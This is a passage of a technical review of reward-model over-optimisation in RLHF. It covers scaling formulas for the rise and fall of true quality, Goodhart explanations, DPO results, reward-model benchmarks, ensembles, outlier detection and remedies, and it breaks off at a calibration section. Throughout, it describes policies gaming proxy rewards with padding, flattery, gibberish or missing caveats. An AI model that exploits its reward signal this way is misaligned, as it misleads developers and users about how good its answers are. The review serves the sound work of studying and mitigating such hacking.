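In both, a larger α means quality rises faster at first, and a larger β means the proxy's errors start to lower quality sooner. The values of α and β differ between the two methods and between proxies.

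Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. The RL formula can't be right for very small distances, because its slope at zero is infinite. The researchers tried a version with a finite slope at zero, but its predictions for larger distances were much worse.

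For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives $\alpha/2\beta$, the distance of the peak, as the maximum score.) The gain returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, twice the distance of the peak. Since the KL divergence is $d^2$, best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence of the peak.

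For RL, the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, which reaches zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. The gain peaks there at $\beta d$. It falls to zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta$, where $d$ is $e$ times its value at the peak. Since the KL divergence is $d^2$, RL loses its whole gain at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the KL divergence of the peak.

These ratios hold for any α and β. If the peak came at 10 nats, then by the formulas the model would return to its starting quality at 40 nats with best-of-n and at about 74 nats with RL. Stopping early also loses little of the gain under these formulas. At half the peak's KL divergence, best-of-n already has 91% of the maximum gain and RL has 95%. At twice the peak's KL divergence, they have 83% and 92%. A developer who can't locate the peak exactly therefore loses less by stopping at half its KL divergence than by going to twice its KL divergence.

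### An example with invented constants

Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.2 for some proxy. These numbers are made up, but they make the best-of-n formula easier to picture. The KL divergence for n samples is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives the following:

| Samples (n) | KL divergence in nats | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
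| 1,407 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 196 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

More than half of the possible gain comes from the first four samples. Going from 100 samples to about 1,400 adds only 0.07, and the loss after that is so slow that erasing the whole gain would take an impractical number of samples. With constants like these, best-of-n would be fairly safe in practice because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

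RL has no such brake. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the length of a run moves the policy about four times as far in nats. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the RL formula puts the peak at 7.4 nats, with a gain of 1.36, and the return to zero at 55 nats. (Using 0.2 for β here would put the peak at almost 3,000 nats, because β does a different job in the two formulas.)

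In the experiments, RL needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. A KL budget that is safe for one method may therefore be far too small or too large for another. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. RL starts with a larger gap between the two scores but reaches a higher peak gold score.

### What changes the curve

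A larger reward model helps fairly predictably. With best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. With RL, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy, so only β fell with size. Small changes in β can have a large effect. In the invented RL example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak gain from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves the peak from 7 nats to 20.

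More comparisons also led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, though the constants didn't follow a clean trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed little better than guessing. Repeating the same data barely helped. Proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons four times over had an average test loss of 0.684, compared with 0.686 after a single pass and 0.693 for pure guessing. A single pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced the loss to 0.655.

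The size of the policy mattered less than one might expect, given that a more capable model could find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the 1.2B policy and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, a caveat that *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) repeats in its review of the evidence.

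Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but left the gold score unchanged. The penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping the run early would have done. In the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, a model trained with a KL penalty ended with a far higher gold score than one trained without it. The two results are compatible, because the unpenalised run may have gone well past its peak. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on the training settings.

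They also used the RL formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model during a run. If developers split a distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gains add up to

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

so retraining adds $\beta d \log k$. Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from eight to sixteen. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances simply add up, and Gao and colleagues didn't run the experiment.

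### Why noise alone does not make quality fall

The simplest explanation for the proxy–gold gap is that the proxy's scores are noisy. Suppose the proxy score $\hat X$ is the gold score $X$ plus an error $Z$ that has nothing to do with quality, and both follow a normal distribution. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then means choosing partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. The expected gold score of an answer with proxy score $\hat x$ is

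$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart. If quality and error have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so an answer that scores two points above average on the proxy is about one point above average in quality. Such a proxy would rank 75% of random pairs correctly, which is close to the accuracy of InstructGPT's reward models.

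However, this kind of noise can't explain why quality falls. The fraction is a fixed number between zero and one, so when the proxy score rises, the expected gold score also rises, but by less. Since the gold scores in the experiment did fall, either the errors have a different distribution or they depend on what the policy writes.

Gao and colleagues suspect that as training goes on, the policy writes answers less and less like those the proxy learned from, and the proxy's rules of thumb stop working. For example, the proxy may go on rewarding length after longer answers have stopped being better. They call this extremal Goodhart and think it is mostly responsible for the β term. The steady fall in β as proxies grow would then mean that larger reward models score unfamiliar answers more accurately. This is an interpretation of the curves, and they didn't test it separately.

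### Errors with heavy tails

The argument about noise assumed that very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out what happens if they are less rare because the errors have a heavy tail. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Stock-market returns are an example.

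Suppose the chance that an answer from the starting model gets a proxy score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that writes such an answer 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 10 points or more in average proxy reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. If it instead writes an answer scoring above 100,000 once in every 10,000 attempts, it still gains about 10 points or more, but the KL divergence falls to about 0.0024 nats. With even rarer, higher-scoring answers, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence. Its true quality barely changes, because nearly all of its answers are the same as before.

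This doesn't work with a thinner tail. If the chance of a score above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, writing answers with scores above 1,000 even 1% of the time would take about 10 nats of KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the KL penalty lets true quality grow without limit if the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit.

With heavy-tailed errors, unlike ordinary noise, quality can rise at first and then fall back as selection becomes more extreme, because the very highest scores are nearly all due to error. But if the errors are independent of quality, average quality can't fall below its starting point, because a better answer is always at least as likely as a worse one to clear a given score. The fitted formulas do go below zero when extrapolated far enough, which independent errors of any kind can't explain.

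Kwa and colleagues also checked the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for ordinary generated text looked close to normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best one they found scored less than two points above average, and it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats, for a gain of about 0.02 points. These reward models seem to have light tails, although the search couldn't cover every possible sequence and one test on random tokens was ambiguous.

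This doesn't explain the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiment, which Kwa and colleagues think most likely happened because the proxy's errors depend on true quality. In their example, the errors average zero at every level of quality, and true quality has a standard deviation of one. The proxy scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but its errors on middling answers have a standard deviation of two. Among answers with a proxy score above five, middling ones outnumber excellent ones by more than ten thousand to one. Selecting only the answers with the highest proxy scores therefore brings average quality all the way back to the middle, even though the errors are unbiased and have light tails. Kwa and colleagues say OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavy-tailed errors, which the open models lack.

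### The same curve in DPO

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* provides the evidence that DPO over-optimises too. Rafael Rafailov and seven colleagues tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, at seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 was the gold judge, comparing each model's summaries with those in the dataset.

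With all three methods, the win rate followed a similar curve, rising and then falling as the KL divergence grew. Many of the 6.9B runs did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The 1B models began to over-optimise almost at once, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

The RL formula fitted these win rates with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well as the RL formula. The data thus support a win rate that rises and then falls with the square root of the KL divergence, but they don't show which formula is right.

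Part of the explanation is that many different policies can fit a limited set of comparisons equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. DPO's loss is at its lowest whenever those two answers are equally likely. This is true of a policy that writes each of them half the time, but also of one that nearly always writes the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated task, all three methods did move probability to sequences outside the data.

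The larger models probably have an advantage because in DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy comes with a larger reward model, which helps in RLHF too. This would explain the apparent conflict with the finding that policy size hardly matters.

Newer results make a general rule about policy size look less likely. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, using a version of DPO in which a separate judge repeatedly compares the policy's latest stories. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, a policy with 8 billion parameters peaked at around step 130 of 460, one with 4 billion at around step 320, and two smaller ones near the end. This is what one would expect if more capable models exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner. When the judge gave its verdict straight away, the larger policies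 reached higher gold scores.

### How much another comparison is worth

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in September 2026, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The smaller of $K$ and $\log M$ limits the gain, so a larger KL budget won't help developers who have few comparisons, and more comparisons won't help if they barely move the policy.

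The proof treats the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy chosen without information about quality gets the average. A policy within $K$ nats of it in KL divergence can gain at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$, and minimizing this limit over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data also limit the gain, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and provide no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2M$. The best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log m}$ above the mean, which is why the bound contains a logarithm.

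Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this limit by taking about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, comparing every pair once and choosing the winner. Taking the square root of a number only halves its logarithm, so when data are the constraint, this strategy gets within a factor of about $\sqrt 2$ of the best possible gain.

For the experiment, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, built on Meta's Llama, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and paired them, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They then trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could reach on 128 new prompts, using best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples.

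For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment can't really test the theory's last step, taking the square root, at this size. With the 1.7B and 4B proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ had a statistically significant advantage over $\log M$ when the labels had no noise. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve still fit reasonably well when the researchers added enough noise to flip about a third of the labels.

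The predicted gain grows slowly with the amount of data. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies it by $\sqrt{\log 300{,}000 / \log 3{,}000}$, which is 1.26. The fitted curves also contain a constant that this formula omits, so the increase for a particular proxy will differ. Under the same formula, a hundredfold increase in data raises the suggested KL budget by only 4.6 nats.

The theory describes the best result that the data allow. A KL budget beyond $\log M$ brings no further gain, but the upper limit doesn't imply that it must do harm, so the formula doesn't describe the decline. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train any policies. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and they list training with human preferences as future work.

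### How far to trust the gold judge

All of these experiments measure quality with another model, the gold judge, which has flaws of its own. If the gold judge overrates confident answers and the proxy learns this from its labels, the policy becomes more confident, both scores go up, and the experiment records an improvement. In such cases the gold score understates the damage. It could also overstate it, because a heavily optimised policy writes text unlike anything in the gold judge's training data, and the judge may score that text too low.

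Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models may make correlated errors and that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. Both the gold judge and the proxies were versions of GPT-3. The gold judge made a plain error on the riddle about the sponge. The answer with the score of 0.55, chosen from 30,000 samples, was that a pothole lets water in and damages passing vehicles, and the gold judge rated it above the correct answer, "A sponge".

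As a precaution, researchers usually make the gold judge much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for any reward model to capture fully. Aouad and colleagues went further by taking the gold judge and the proxies from different model families, which should reduce the quirks they share. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) calls the difference between synthetic and real settings an important concern, and adds a test without a gold model that compares answers from different stages of training.

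The best reason to believe in the rise and fall is still that OpenAI's labellers also saw it in 2020. The exact position of the peak is less trustworthy because it depends on what the gold reward model can detect. The gold score also gives little information about which kind of reliability has suffered. Wang and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to a combination of exploits, including padding, flattery and made-up reasoning. Any of these could cause a half-point drop, but only some make the answers less accurate.

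Raychev and colleagues trained a gold model with 32 billion parameters on pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. The model agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges on the gold model's labels and used those judges to train policies. In seven of eight settings, policies trained with judges that gave an immediate verdict wrote better stories, according to the gold model, than policies trained with judges that reasoned first.

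The researchers then had another, much larger Qwen3 model compare the best stories from two of those settings, and it picked the ones the gold model rated higher in only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, the gold model's ratings were 135 Elo points apart, which on the usual scale means the higher-rated stories should win about 69% of the time, but the second model picked them in 17 of 40 comparisons. In the other, the gap was 269 points, which implies about 82%, and the second model picked the higher-rated stories in 25 of 40. The samples are small, the gold ratings are uncertain, and the second judge is also a language model from the same family. Raychev and colleagues call the check inconclusive.

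In the setting with the 135-point lead, 94% of the stories that the gold model rated highly began with the same line. The gold model received only two stories at a time, so it could not penalise the repetition.

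## Reward-model benchmarks and ensembles

Judging a policy after training shows how much quality it lost, but by then the developers have paid for the run. Testing the reward model beforehand would be much cheaper. Developers usually do this with a benchmark, a fixed set of answers that people or programs have sorted into better and worse.

### How a benchmark scores a reward model

*RewardBench* (2024) tests a reward model on prompts with two answers each, a better one ("chosen") and a worse one ("rejected"). The model is correct when it scores the chosen answer higher, so random guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

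*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the test harder by using three rejected answers. The reward model has to score the chosen answer above all three, so guessing earns 25%. A reward model that scores the chosen answer above any single rejected one 90% of the time would score it above all three about 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and the final score is the unweighted average of the domain scores. Five domains cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as "Answer without the letter u"), maths, safety and staying on topic. The sixth, Ties, asks questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Otherwise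 RLHF might train the policy to prefer "red" to "green" even though both are correct.

The top reward model in the paper's results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic, but 84.6% on factual accuracy and 66.3% on following precise instructions. The factual labels came from two language models that had to agree on whether an answer was accurate, so the benchmark would count a wrong answer as right if both models missed a convincing error.

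### What the score predicts

Malik and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts results under optimisation. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose, so the benchmark predicts results well for best-of-n sampling.

The benchmark was much less useful for PPO. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against 17 of the reward models. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a DPO model trained on the same comparisons reached 60.3. The worst reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the DPO model's level. When the reward model and the policy came from different base models, performance dropped sharply, even with some of the highest-scoring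 reward models.

Malik and colleagues report only the best checkpoint of each run, so these figures don't measure any quality later lost to over-optimisation. A poor PPO result also doesn't prove reward hacking, because the policy may have learned little.

Earlier studies had also found a weak link between reward-model accuracy and policy performance. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a weak positive correlation, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative one among the top models on the original RewardBench. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues, adds that reward models grading each step of a solution are often better at selecting answers but can suffer severe reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

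### A benchmark designed to predict over-optimisation

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses maths problems, where true quality is whether the answer is right. It therefore measures the loss in correct answers, which is closer to reliability than a gold model's score.

They took 14 public reward models and had each one choose among up to 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems. They then fitted the best-of-n formula from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to two curves, the true reward $f$ and the reward model's own score $g$, and compared the areas under them:

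$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $k$ is the furthest point reached. If the reward model's score tracks the true reward exactly, γ is zero. In the earlier invented example, the true gain is $x(1 - 0.2x)$. If the reward model's score rises in a straight line, $g = x$, γ would be about 0.48 after 1,024 samples. γ can be high when the two curves have separated, even if accuracy has not fallen.

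Measuring γ requires generating more than 500,000 answers for each reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a benchmark that would predict it with less computation. They compared 16 designs, six of which appear below. The last column gives r², the share of the variation in γ that the benchmark score explains, for a policy specialised in maths.

| Right answers | Wrong answers | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
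| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.03 |
| The same solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.18 |
| The same solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o answer in different styles | 0.21 |
| The same solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| The same solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
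| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The first row shows how the original RewardBench tested maths, a method that predicted almost nothing. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the rewritten ones 407, so a reward model could often tell the human solutions from GPT-4's longer ones without checking the maths. Tests that used wrong answers from many different models were far more predictive, probably because those answers contain more kinds of error.

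γ also predicted how well policies did after PPO, with an r² above 0.7. Its strong correlation with best-of-64 results is less impressive, because γ itself comes from best-of-n sampling, partly on the same problems. The benchmark that predicted γ best was not the one that predicted PPO results best. One design with an r² near 0.9 for γ had 0.74 for PPO, while another had more than 0.83. Kim and colleagues take this as a case of Goodhart's law and advise against designing benchmarks to match γ as closely as possible. With only 14 reward models, though, a gap of that size could be chance.

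### Accurate reward models that train slowly

Accuracy predicts PPO results poorly partly because it doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model that scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 may rank them perfectly, but PPO learns from the differences between scores, which are tiny here. Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking, which helps explain why the benchmark predicted its results better.

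Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low reward variance, meaning a small spread of scores over the policy's own answers, makes training slow, however accurate the reward model is. The minimum time for a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes it ten times as long. The same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another, so no single ranking of reward models can hold for every policy.

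For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on labels from a larger reward model, which served as the true reward. The five differed in how many of their training comparisons used the policy's own answers rather than answers from a public dataset. The researchers also made a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but gave scores that were much closer together.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers | Reward variance |
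|---|---|---|---|
| 100% the policy's own answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 50% the policy's own answers | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 0% the policy's own answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlations depend on which reward models were compared, and don't mean that accuracy is harmful, since one of the models ranked answers perfectly but was designed to improve the policy slowly.

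The third row matters more for reward hacking. A benchmark made from the dataset's answers would rank the reward model in that row as the best of the five trained ones, although it was the least accurate on the policy's own outputs. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind gave poor results and tended to cause hacking.

High variance does not prevent reward hacking either. In another experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance. Policies trained on it showed the largest increase in the reward it assigned, without a matching gain in true reward.

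### Gibberish and missing caveats

A reward model can have an error that does not show up in a benchmark of ordinary answers but still determines what the policy learns, like the rare flaw in the earlier calculation.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for such errors in the Skywork model that topped RewardBench 2. They trained a language model to raise Skywork's score, with no KL penalty and no restriction to ordinary language. On 100 test prompts, reference answers from GPT-5 averaged 17.5 points. The trained model's gibberish averaged 33.6 and 43.8 points in two versions of the experiment, and it beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt 97.6% and 100% of the time, respectively. Random tokens averaged −3.4, so the reward model doesn't give high scores to just anything strange.

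Taken literally, a 26-point gap in the Bradley–Terry formula means that people would prefer the gibberish by odds of more than 200 billion to one. Kwa and colleagues had searched a different reward model and found nothing even two points above average, so their evidence that reward models lack extreme errors may not apply to this one.

Ordinary RLHF would probably not reach this gibberish. With β at 0.05, as in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, a gain of 26 points offsets the KL penalty for an answer about 525 nats less probable than a normal one. That allows about a quarter of a nat per token in a 2,000-token answer, while the garbled summaries of 2020 required about five. Repeated fragments may require less, so this is only a rough guide. In any case, a person would immediately recognize the text as gibberish.

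A bad answer that looks good is a bigger danger for reliability. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that includes 784 pairs of answers on law, policy and compliance. Two lawyers wrote or revised the good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to add a single fault, such as missing caveats, while keeping its length and structure. Eight reward models scored the good answer higher in 21% to 77% of these pairs, depending on the model. A policy trained on the worst of them could gain points by sounding surer than it should, and a reader without legal training might not notice.

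### Flagging unusual answers during training

Developers can also watch for hacking while the policy trains. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, looked at the list of numbers that their reward model uses to represent each answer. Answers that GPT-4 had identified as hacked lay far from those of the supervised model. They measured this with the Mahalanobis distance:

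$$D^2 = (h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)$$

Here $h$ is the representation of the new answer, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the supervised model's answers. With a single feature, $D$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, it also accounts for how they vary together. If long answers usually have many headings, a short answer with many headings is an outlier, but a long one with as many is not.

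If the supervised model's representations are normally distributed, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a distance at least that large. Miao and colleagues flag an answer when this probability is below a threshold such as 1%. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability is the share of the policy's answers that they flag. With a 1% threshold, it should be about 1% for the supervised model, so a rise to 20% during training would be a reason to stop early or strengthen the penalty.

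The measure needs no gold judge during the run, but it detects unusual answers rather than bad ones. It might flag a policy that learned something useful the supervised model never learned, and it could miss an answer whose only fault is a missing caveat. Since GPT-4 identified the hacked examples, the evidence covers only the kinds of hacking that GPT-4 recognises.

### Ensembles and the errors they share

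The oldest of these remedies is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues, 2023) tested this using either the lowest score in the ensemble or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced hacking, as measured by a gold reward model. It also reports the main limitation, found by Eisenstein and colleagues in 2023, which is that policies still exploit a misleading feature if every model in the ensemble rewards it.

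Invented scores for three answers show why. The penalty in the last column is the variance of the five scores.

| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Average | Lowest | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer, true quality 2 | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| Flawed, true quality 1, one model overrates it | 6.5, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 | −2.74 |
| Flawed, true quality 1, all five overrate it | 3.0, 2.9, 3.1, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

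A plain average ranks the second answer above the good one, and both cautious rules correct this. Neither helps with the third answer, because there is no disagreement among the five reward models to penalise, and even the lowest score is too high. Adding more reward models wouldn't help if they made the same error.

Ensemble members trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some errors. If labellers tended to choose longer or more confident answers, every member can learn that tendency. Ensembles are better suited to reducing errors that come from chance differences in training. Zhang and colleagues note that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar text.

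### Remedies tested by training a policy

A pessimistic reward model gives answers low scores unless the data support higher ones. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly used their reward model to select the best of several answers, then trained it to score those selections lower relative to a reference policy while still predicting the human comparisons. This training removes an overrated answer's advantage unless the comparisons support it.

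On the Reddit summarisation task, the pessimistic reward model raised the win rate of best-of-n sampling against human summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. The summaries still lost more often than they won, but the gain is substantial for changing only the reward model. Xu and colleagues also ran PPO on the pessimistic reward model without any KL penalty. The policy moved far from its starting point and still performed about as well as DPO and similar methods, or better, so a large KL divergence is not harmful in itself. However, their theoretical guarantee only compares the method with policies that the dataset covers, and pessimism can't correct human comparisons that favour bad answers.

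Miao and colleagues tried to keep misleading features out of the reward model. Their information-bottleneck method trains the model's internal representation to carry as much information as possible about which answer people chose, and as little as possible about everything else in the text. During PPO, a further penalty discourages answers with a large Mahalanobis distance. With GPT-4 as the judge, policies trained with this reward model consistently beat the supervised model more often than policies trained with a standard one did, and the penalty raised their win rates further. But length helps predict human choices, so there is no clear reason to expect the bottleneck to discard it.

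Ono and colleagues change how the policy learns from the reward model but leave the reward model itself unchanged. In their version of RLHF, the policy generates several answers to a prompt. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If an error in the reward model gives a bad answer's advantage the wrong sign, training makes that answer more likely.

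They therefore calculate how much the last layer of the reward model would have to change to flip each sign:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

$A_j$ is the advantage of answer $j$, $h_j$ is its representation, and $\bar h$ is the group's average representation. The method multiplies the advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ sets how cautious the method is. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.5, but their representations lie 2 and 10 units from the average. Their Δ values are then 0.25 and 0.05. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the first answer keeps 80% of its influence on training and the second keeps none.

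Ono and colleagues tested this method in full reinforcement learning on summarisation and general instructions. It had the highest win rate in most settings, as measured by a gold reward model, and the methods it beat included an ensemble. But it has a similar weakness to ensembles. If the reward model has learned an error so firmly that a small change wouldn't flip the sign, the method treats the error as reliable.

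### Fresh comparisons during training

New human judgements of the policy's latest answers could correct an error that all existing reward models share, if the labellers notice it. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit but didn't test it. Razin and colleagues' results for five reward models offer some indirect support. Switching all the training comparisons to the policy's own answers raised accuracy on those answers from 58.7% to 66.0%. However, the labels came from another reward model and the answers came from the policy before RLHF, so this didn't test repeated human labelling.

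Some researchers update the reward model without new labels. Ono and colleagues describe a method from 2025 that gives more weight to old comparisons that resemble what the policy now writes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) uses the policy's internal states to adapt the reward model during training. One of its examples is a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Adapting the reward model may stop the policy from exploiting one fixed pattern, but if the original labels favoured apologies, only new judgements can show that people want fewer.

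### A remedy tested only on the reward model

HARVE, the method that Liu, Bo and colleagues propose alongside their legal benchmark, edits a finished reward model without retraining it. The last step of such a model is a weighted sum, $r = w^\top h$, where $h$ represents the answer and $w$ holds the weights. The researchers take pairs in which the faulty answer scored higher, and average the difference between the two representations to find the direction that fooled the model. They do this for the three or four kinds of fault that the model handles worst, and then subtract the part of $w$ that points in those directions:

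$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

$P$ projects onto the directions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. When $\alpha$ is 1, moving an answer's representation along one of these directions no longer changes its score.

The edit raised accuracy on the targeted faults (the share of pairs in which the good answer scored higher) by 21.1 percentage points overall, and by 15 to 36 points for individual reward models. Fine-tuning on the same kind of examples helped less. Accuracy sometimes fell on other pairs. One 8-billion-parameter model dropped from 84.5% to 79.8% on pairs where polished writing hid a flaw.

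These results come from pairs of finished answers, so the policy had no chance to adapt to the edited reward model. A policy trained against that model could move to a fault that the edit didn't target, or express an old one in a new way. The 21-point gain therefore can't be compared with Xu and colleagues' 7.2, which is a change in how often the selected answers won.

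## GPT-4's confidence before and after RLHF

A policy that learns to leave out caveats can lose calibration without losing accuracy. The best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after RLHF is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). GPT-4 is several generations old, but researchers still rely on the result. In September 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cited it to support the claim that RLHF hurts calibration even when accuracy improves.

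### OpenAI's two plots

OpenAI tested GPT-4's confidence on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the researchers took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as GPT-4's confidence in each option. They grouped the options by probability and checked how often those in each group were correct. They did this for the pre-trained model, which had only learned to predict text, and for the post-trained model, whose training included RLHF.

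The usual summary of such a plot is the expected calibration error (ECE):

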